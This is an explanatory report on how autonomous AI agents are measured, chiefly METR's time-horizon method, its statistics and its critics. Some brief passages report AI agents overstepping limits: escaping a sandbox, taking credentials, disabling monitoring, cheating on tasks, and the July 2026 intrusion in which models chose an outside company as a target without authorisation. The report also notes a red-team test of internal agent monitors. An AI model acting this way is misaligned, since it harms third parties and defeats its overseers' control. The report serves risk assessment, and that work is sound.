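# Evidence on Autonomous Task Performance by AI Systems

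## What autonomous task performance means and what kinds of evidence exist

Autonomous task performance is when an AI system completes work with many steps under little or no human direction. Most such systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. With the right software around them, these models write and repair computer programs, search the web, use ordinary office applications and analyse data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists OpenAI's Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research among the products that brought such systems to the public.

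Businesses want to know how much work they can hand over to AI systems, while regulators and safety researchers want to know what happens when a system acts for a long time without anyone watching each step. Their gravest concern is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, lists loss of control among four risks that developers must always assess.

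### From model to agent

A language model alone takes in text and returns text, so it can write code but cannot run it. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions it requests, and feeds the results back. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, using each result to choose its next action without a human at each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

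For example, the owner of a web shop might find that invoices print the day and month in the wrong order and ask an agent to fix it. The harness sends the model this request with a list of three tools, for reading files, changing files and running commands. The model returns text in an agreed format that calls for a search of the shop's code for the word "date". The harness runs the search, adds the three file names it finds to the text so far, and sends everything back. The model's next output is a request to open one of the files. A few rounds later, the model rewrites a line and calls for the shop's automatic tests. One test fails because a monthly report relied on the old order. The harness adds the error message to the text, the model's next output corrects the report, and the tests pass. The harness stops the loop when the model returns a short account of the changes with no tool request.

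Nobody wrote down the order of these steps beforehand, and the failed test changed which steps followed. An ordinary script would have stopped when the test failed. The harness also limits the run, such as by setting a maximum time or amount of text, and it can require a person to approve each action. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for each model before the main test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

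If the agent mistakenly deleted data on the shop's live server, it could destroy real orders. Developers and testers therefore often confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. A sandbox is itself software, so people can misconfigure it, and it may have flaws they don't know about.

A transcript records an agent's actions during a run, their results and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Much of what is known about agents comes from reading transcripts, but not every developer can assemble complete ones. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent, but when outside customers build agents on its models, it receives separate requests that it cannot reliably join into sessions.

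### Five senses of "autonomous"

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators now use. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales for AI agents are based on how well the agent performs tasks, others on the agent's role towards its user, and others on the user's role towards the agent. Reports about agents use the word "autonomous" in at least five senses.

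Autonomous task performance may refer to the length of the task, measured by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted figure of this kind, measures difficulty, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as how long an AI system can work independently. A long task must also be more than a collection of separate short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

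How long the agent itself runs is a separate measure. Anthropic times Claude Code from when it starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and calls the result an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model can do the same work in less time, as can several agents working in parallel, while an agent that gets stuck takes longer.

A third meaning of autonomy concerns how many steps an agent takes between human interventions. People intervene when they approve an action in advance, interrupt a run or answer the agent's question. Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from lowest to highest: an operator directs the work and the agent helps on command; a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent; a consultant supplies knowledge and preferences while the agent leads; an approver makes a decision only where the agent needs one;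 and an observer can only monitor. They treat the level as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. In one of their examples, an agent that has only a calculator runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has high autonomy even though it can do very little. Interventions are also hard to count. Forty approvals look like close supervision in a log even if the user read none of the requests, and when Anthropic had its model Claude classify customers' records, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

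"Autonomous" can also mean that the system chose its own goal. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes between the authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, and to start it. The shop's owner started the invoice repair, and the agent decided how to break it into parts. This division becomes less clear as instructions get broader. For example, an agent told to cut the shop's computing costs will choose aims that the owner never named.

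Finally, "autonomous" can mean that nobody authorised what the system did. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, lists ways an agent can exceed its bounds: leaving its sandbox, entering a system it has no right to access, obtaining credentials nobody issued to it, disabling monitoring or changing its own permissions. In the July 2026 intrusion named in the title, OpenAI's staff set the test, but the models chose an outside company as their target without anyone's authorisation. Permission can also come from someone who has no right to give it, such as a user who tells an agent to enter someone else's computer.

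A hypothetical case shows how far the meanings of autonomy can diverge. A web shop has an agent check every five minutes, for thirty days, whether its site is working. The agent makes 8,640 checks over 720 hours without human intervention, so it scores very high on running time and on steps between interventions. Yet each check would take a person less than a minute, the owner chose the goal, and every action is authorised. The shop then asks the same agent to work on a fault in its stock database that would occupy an engineer for two days. The agent finds the cause in forty minutes and stops six times for approval, so the task is long in human time, but the run is short and closely supervised. If the agent had also opened the payroll server with a password from an old file, it would have taken an unauthorised action without necessarily changing the task's difficulty, its length in human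 time or the duration of the run.

The model and the harness are the same in both jobs. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, and says it depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees the model and how the product is designed.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

To establish what a system might do in a particular deployment, assessors need to know what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow. A record of what it did in a different deployment is not enough.

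*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, in which a capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes having a capability (competence) from successfully displaying it (performance). Failures are hard to interpret because a poorly designed harness, a small computing budget or a faulty task can hide an ability that the system has. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation.

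Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, is the standard mathematics for relating ability to difficulty. It puts a test-taker's ability *a* and a question's difficulty *d* on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). This is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases.

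Propensity is what a system tends to do unasked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) frames the question as how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. Propensity measurement is less mature than capability measurement. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most existing indicators only average a tendency over a collection of cases, and it extends the curves of item response theory to propensities. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. An agent that oversteps its permissions once in a thousand runs will show nothing in about nine out of ten tests of a hundred runs each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when an agent meets unknown other agents in a changing environment, its propensities may shift, making earlier results outdated. A company has to rely more on capability tests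 when it knows less about the conditions of use.

Opportunity covers a system's access to networks, accounts and tools, the permissions people have granted it, and the safeguards they have switched off. Other writers call these affordances. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Code of Practice requires developers to examine affordances and propensities as well as capabilities.

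A threat assessment needs all three because an unauthorised act requires a system that is in a position to do it, attempts it and succeeds. The probability for a single run is the product of three terms:

P(act) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given opportunity and attempt)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs an agent 10,000 times a month. One run in a hundred has access to payment systems, one in a thousand of those runs attempts an unauthorised transfer, and half the attempts succeed. The company should expect 0.05 successful unauthorised transfers a month, or one every twenty months. If it gave every run access to payment systems, it should expect five a month from the same model. A capability test would measure only how often attempts succeed, and the number of past transfers would be a poor guide to the number after the company expanded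 access.

The terms also affect one another, which limits how well anyone can estimate them separately. An agent skilled enough to find a flaw in its sandbox creates opportunities its operators never gave it. When a person directs the misuse, the intention comes from that person, and the relevant propensity is the model's readiness to comply.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these questions comes from people with different purposes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this evidence scattered and unevenly evaluated, and says many tests report scores without connecting them to risk.

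| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What it measures directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed task suites | Independent research groups, developers | Success on set tasks of known or estimated human duration | Tasks tidier than real work |
| Whole-project tests | Academic and independent researchers | Whether an agent delivers a complete piece of work that judges accept | Few cases, and scores that depend on the judges |
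| Government evaluations | State AI institutes | Capability in areas that bear on public safety, often before release | Test conditions unlike those of ordinary use |
| Developers' internal records | AI companies | Running times, approvals, interruptions and output in actual use | The company selects and classifies its own data |
| Incident reports | Developers, victims, outside investigators, public monitors | What an agent did in one event | Unknown number of runs without an incident |
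| Reports of achievements or misuse | Developers, users, security teams | A result, with an account of how it came about | Selection of striking cases, and an unclear human share |

Timed tasks are tidy because they have to be scored. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while in real workplaces goals change midway and colleagues may disagree on whether a job was done well. Task suites also become saturated, which means that the best models solve most of the tasks and the test no longer gives an upper bound on their ability. Whole-project tests come closer to ordinary work, but each takes far more labour to set up and judge, so researchers can run only a few.

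Developers' records come from actual use instead of an artificial setting. However, they show what users allowed an agent to do, which may be less than it could have done, and each set covers only one company's customers. A company can also see only its own part of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that a person may later review the work of an agent that appears to run unattended, without that review showing in its data, and that some of the riskiest actions in its records were probably security tests.

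Of the kinds of evidence in the table, only incident reports can show capability, propensity and opportunity together outside a planned test. Calculating a rate from them requires the exposure, meaning the number of runs or hours in which an incident could have happened, and companies seldom publish it. The reports also vary in quality. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in that intergovernmental organisation's public incident monitor, relies on an AI-generated summary. A thorough inquiry requires much more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the chance to run the models involved. Covino and colleagues argue that American state laws are unlikely to compel answers about an event like the July intrusion, which leaves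 the public dependent on what companies disclose voluntarily.

Reports of achievements and misuse similarly depend on who is reporting, usually someone with a reason to publish, such as a company announcing a discovery or a security team describing an attack it stopped. Failed attempts go unreported, and the hours people spent choosing the problem and discarding bad output may go unreported too.

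Outside reviewers can contribute to several of these kinds of evidence. METR, for example, has published pre-release tests of models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and an account of an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

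## Timed task suites and METR's time horizon

A timed task suite is a set of tasks that both AI agents and skilled people attempt, with the people's completion times recorded. These times put very different tasks on one scale, so testers can state an agent's ability in minutes or hours instead of as a score on a particular test. METR introduced one such measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

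In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the general technique "capability anchoring" and name the Lexile Framework, a reading scale, as a forerunner. Testers estimate ability and task difficulty from a record of passes and failures, then tie difficulty to something people readily understand. METR ties it to human working time. Its measure is therefore only as good as the match between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for an AI system.

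### From single tasks to a trend

METR takes its tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of short tasks called SWAA. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A short task may ask for a fact that takes a few minutes to find with a web search. One of the longest, speeding up a program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours. Every task has written instructions, a place for the answer and a program that scores it. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run an agent on the whole suite many times.

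METR then pays professionals in these fields, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task typically has about four human attempts, and METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in two, three and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 3.6 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.3, so one slow person affects the result less. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked a usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite and relied on an expert's figure instead.

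The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it produces. METR uses software to flag runs in which the agent may have passed by cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but their speed does not count towards the result.

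These runs give a record of passes and failures on tasks of known human length. METR fits an S-shaped curve to this record:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the steepness, or how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* equals 1 and the chance of success is one half. This is the curve used in item response theory, with ability set to *b* × ln *h* and difficulty to *b* × ln *t*. Because difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time, every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

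Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For example, METR's January 2026 figures put the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, which is one doubling every 4.9 months. METR's line, which also includes the leading models released between and after these two, gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the fitting procedure does not force the growth to look exponential.

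### The formula applied to Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 27 minutes *p* is 0.8, so (27/289)^b must equal one quarter. Taking logarithms gives *b* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58.

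With *h* = 289 and *b* = 0.58, the fit gives the following chances of success:

| Length of task in human time | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

Success thus falls slowly over a very wide range of task lengths. An agent with a horizon of almost five hours fails more than a third of two-hour tasks, but completes more than two fifths of tasks that take a full working day. The figures for the shortest and longest tasks are extrapolations. Few tasks in the suite were long enough to test the prediction for a 52-hour task, and the prediction for a 7-second task depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

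The curve for Opus 4.5 was unusually flat. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. At that ratio, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of nearly an hour, but its actual 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Its 50% horizon was well above the 173 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before. The Decoder concluded that the model stood out mainly on longer tasks.

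Part of the pattern may come from the formula. METR acknowledges that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. If a new model matches an older one on short tasks but solves several more of the longest, its fitted curve is flatter and crosses the 80% line at a shorter task length, even though the model is no worse at anything. METR thought a more flexible curve would be better, but said the 80% figure had begun as a check on the main result and that it wanted a method people could easily understand.

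A 50% chance can also mean two different things. An agent could pass every two-hour task in half its attempts, or it could always pass half of the tasks and never pass the others. METR's results for GPT-5 fell between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task had a unanimous result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent.

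This affects how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. If instead a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest are coin tosses, the figure is only 58%. The average largely reflects a split between tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than unreliability on each task, and human time alone does not show which group a task belongs to.

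### Time Horizon 1 and 1.1

METR's original suite, later named Time Horizon 1, had 170 tasks. The March 2025 paper used it to measure models going back to 2019 and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months. The leading model in that paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour. Only 14 of the tasks took people eight hours or more, so the suite had few tasks long enough to test the limits of the models that followed during 2025.

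METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat on them. METR also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, leaving out those that were no longer available, needed major changes to the harness, or had been far from the best when they were released.

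| | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon (95% interval) | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old values for models before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
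| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks and runs from the data, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite but not for systematic error in the human times, and METR had measured those times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

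Growth since 2023 also looked faster with the new suite, because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR's estimates fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The harness and testing software had a smaller effect, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in METR's own software than in Inspect on the same tasks.

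A horizon that doubles every 165 days grows 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 6.9-fold for a doubling time of 131 days and 17-fold for 89 days. The 89-day figure is the least secure of the three because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models, and METR published no interval for it. The interval for the 131-day figure ran from 107 to 161 days, so the older estimate of 165 lies just outside it.

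### Saturation

During 2026 the best models began to saturate this suite too. To locate an agent's 50% point, testers need shorter tasks that it mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. If the agent fails too few tasks, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

An error that METR (2026) corrected in March illustrates this sensitivity. METR had made a mistake in applying regularisation, a penalty in its fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Recent models had failed too few tasks to determine their curves precisely, so arbitrary choices in the fitting procedure had more influence on their estimates. METR's January figures, including those for Opus 4.5 in the table, predate this correction.

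Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

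In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Because the Mythos figure is a lower limit, it shows that the model was well beyond models from a year earlier, but not by how much, or whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

Without a usable upper limit, some forecasters turned to indirect estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number with no natural unit. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available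 models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond the observed range.

### TH2 and tasks that last a week

METR published results from a longer suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement, on which models did worse.

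According to published accounts, the leading models can finish tasks that take a human about a week. Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among these models and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This doubling time is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days that METR had calculated with Time Horizon 1.1 for the periods since 2024 and since 2023, respectively.

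The new level is also about where the old trend would have put it. If a working week is 40 hours, the new level is two and a half times the lower limit METR gave for Mythos Preview. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that increase takes a little under five months, and OpenAI began releasing Astra four months after METR published the Mythos figure. The agreement is weak evidence because the older number was only a lower limit and the two figures come from different tasks, but it does count against the idea that the high readings of early 2026 came only from a saturated suite.

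The human times for the longest tasks are now the weakest part of the measurement. Timing several engineers for a week or more on each task would be very expensive, and estimates rely on judgment rather than observation. An error of the same proportion at every task length would scale all the horizons equally without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would also change the trend.

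Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks it puts at 40 hours really take 20. A measured rise from one hour to 40 is 5.3 doublings, which takes 19 months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months. The true rise over those 19 months would be 4.3 doublings, so the true doubling time would be 4.4 months. Growth would still be exponential and fast, but the claim that models can now do a week's work would overstate the length of the tasks by a factor of two.

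### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

Estimated times are one source of uncertainty. Another is METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data for the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, *f*, that can bend but never slopes downwards:

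log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each AI system has its own ability, α, but all systems share the steepness β and the curve *f*. If *f* is a straight line, this becomes METR's formula with the same steepness for all systems. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarity among related tasks and agreement among repeated runs.

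To compare the formulas, they divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups, fitted each formula to four groups and used it to predict results on the fifth. They repeated this until every group had been the test group, and scored the predictions on twelve measures. Both of their versions scored better than the straight line on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

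This is because *f* is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI system, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For several models of that period, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

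This finding casts more doubt on reading the horizon as a literal number of minutes than on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each system's ability, α, on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. They suggest that METR's formula may have been measuring general ability on the suite rather well, because a model's position depends on its results on all the tasks and the flat stretch affects only some of them. The chart is therefore reliable evidence of whether models are improving, but a less reliable guide to which tasks a model with a 10-minute horizon could do in 2024.

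Their tests are also relevant to Claude Opus 4.5's flat curve. METR fits a separate steepness for each model, but a formula with one steepness for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better by eleven of the twelve scores. Much of the apparent variation in steepness between models is therefore probably noise. If so, the 27-minute figure may have understated Opus 4.5's reliability.

No one can check in advance whether the same relationship holds for longer tasks. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied ended at about 30 hours, and they warned that difficulty might flatten or steepen again beyond that length. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for an agent than week-long ones, perhaps because the extra time goes into more of the same kind of work, a modest improvement could raise horizons from a week to a month. Horizons could instead stall while models continue to improve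 on everything else, if long tasks depend on abilities that shorter ones don't require, such as noticing after ten days that the plan was mistaken.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a related model to the Time Horizon 1.1 data with four different assumptions about how ability grows over time. All four fit the existing results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The post also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR defends the exponential trend by arguing that it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. That last point supports the critics as much as METR, because if the early parts look alike, the data so far cannot show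 whether growth will level off.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real work and that human time is comparable across tasks, but other critics question these assumptions. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or endanger the public. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human comparison relies on what he calls an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers.

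Witkin's discussion of the tasks relies largely on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to score the answer, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require an agent to conserve a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake.

METR accepts most of this, and says that in its original paper agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring. In its defence, METR says it does not claim that an 8-hour horizon would allow a model to automate jobs, and it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam calculates that models inside Google and OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of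 about 9 and 16 minutes, which is an example of how far horizons can diverge.

METR also points to similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons differ in length. In a discussion at Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin replied that those measurements share many of the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are equally artificial, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks. Shared faults would make the measurements' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. There is also direct evidence that the method does not work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relationship between human time and AI success on video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues later found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The relationship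 is strong overall on METR's software tasks, so the horizon is informative about software work with a checkable answer, but extending it to other work requires separate evidence.

The complaint about the human sample concerns both who the people were and how few there were. METR says its contractors are skilled professionals and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are not a random sample of programmers, but the measure is meant to show how long a task takes a competent person. The small number is harder to defend, because with about four attempts per task, some of them failures, one unusually fast or slow person can change a task's estimated length considerably. These errors tend to cancel out over 228 tasks, but much less so among the few long tasks on which the latest horizons depend.

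METR suspects that its measured times are too long for a person in an ordinary job, because its contractors see each task for the first time, while an employee would already know the code and the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster.

A bias of that size would reduce a 40-hour horizon to four hours of an experienced employee's time. It would affect timing less, because a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings. A tenfold error in the human times would delay any given milestone by almost two years at the original seven-month doubling time, or by one year at 3.6 months. METR could therefore be badly wrong about the length of the tasks and still be roughly right about when models will reach a given length, provided that growth continues and the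 error stays the same. Witkin's criticism applies most strongly to people who use the chart to say what AI can do in a workplace now.

### The 50% bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to using 50% success as the standard. A business would not let a bookkeeper work unsupervised if half the accounts came out wrong, and time horizons are much shorter at a higher standard. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from almost five hours at 50% success to less than half an hour at 80%.

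METR answers that a higher standard is much harder to measure. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to obtain. Under the formula's original fit, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person seven seconds or less. Faulty tasks would also dominate the result. If three of 228 tasks had scoring programs that rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score less than 99%.

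METR adds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels. Results since Opus 4.5 give this some support. That model's 80% horizon was close to those of older models, but Naam reads METR's later chart as showing about four hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that ninefold increase may come from the change of task suite and the corrected fitting procedure, but it is too large for reliability to have stopped improving. The data stop at 80%, and success at that level is weak evidence about the rare failures that separate 99% from 99.9%. Those failures could have different causes, such as ambiguous instructions or a tool that occasionally breaks.

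The right standard depends on how much harm a failure does and whether somebody can detect it. A programmer who can test each result may benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, since checking is quick and a failed attempt does little harm. An unattended agent that pays invoices needs to be far more reliable, because its errors take effect before anyone sees them. Even 50% may be too strict when assessing the danger from an agent that breaks into computers, because an attacker who can try many targets needs only one success.

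## Tests on whole projects and on work that needs judgement

Automatic scoring keeps much ordinary work out of task suites. A program can check that a web shop's invoices print the right date, but people have to judge whether a redesigned invoice looks trustworthy to customers. A suite either leaves that job out or replaces it with something a program can measure, such as whether the shop's address appears. Naam calls this a selection bias in favour of cut-and-dried tasks.

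Training also favours tasks whose results are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software strengthens whatever led to success, so every attempt must be judged quickly and easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that work with less checkable results may not have seen the same speedup. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as one example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Suites of checkable tasks therefore test models on the kind of work they have practised most.

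Expert judges let testers set open-ended work, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure follows from the first if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, because each then accepts an eighth that the other rejects, which is half of its acceptances.

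### Long tasks that a program can still score

Some tests keep automatic scoring but make the work longer or harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on complete office workflows that involve several applications, specialised software and realistic input files. It has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). When the agent finishes, an evaluation program checks the state of the computer and gives the task a score of up to 1.

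Testers can summarise these scores as binary accuracy, which is the share of tasks with a full score of 1, or as partial accuracy, which is the average score over all 108 tasks. Suppose every task has 20 checks and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one. Its partial accuracy will be about 95%, but it will pass all 20 checks on only about 36% of tasks.

The same agent could therefore get a full-completion score of 20.6% and a partial score of 72.6% if it finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned about two thirds of the marks on the rest. A partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6%. If one developer published the lower figure and another later published the higher one, readers could not tell from the two numbers how much agents had improved.

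Scores of the same kind are also comparable only if the test conditions are the same. The benchmark's main official baselines typically act only through the screen, by clicking and typing, whereas LongHorizon-Harness also lets an agent run commands directly. Some tasks require information or permission from a user, who is played by a language model. In the LongHorizon-Harness runs where qwen3.7-plus was the agent, it also played the user and was part of the evaluator, so any blind spot in the model could have affected both the work and its assessment.

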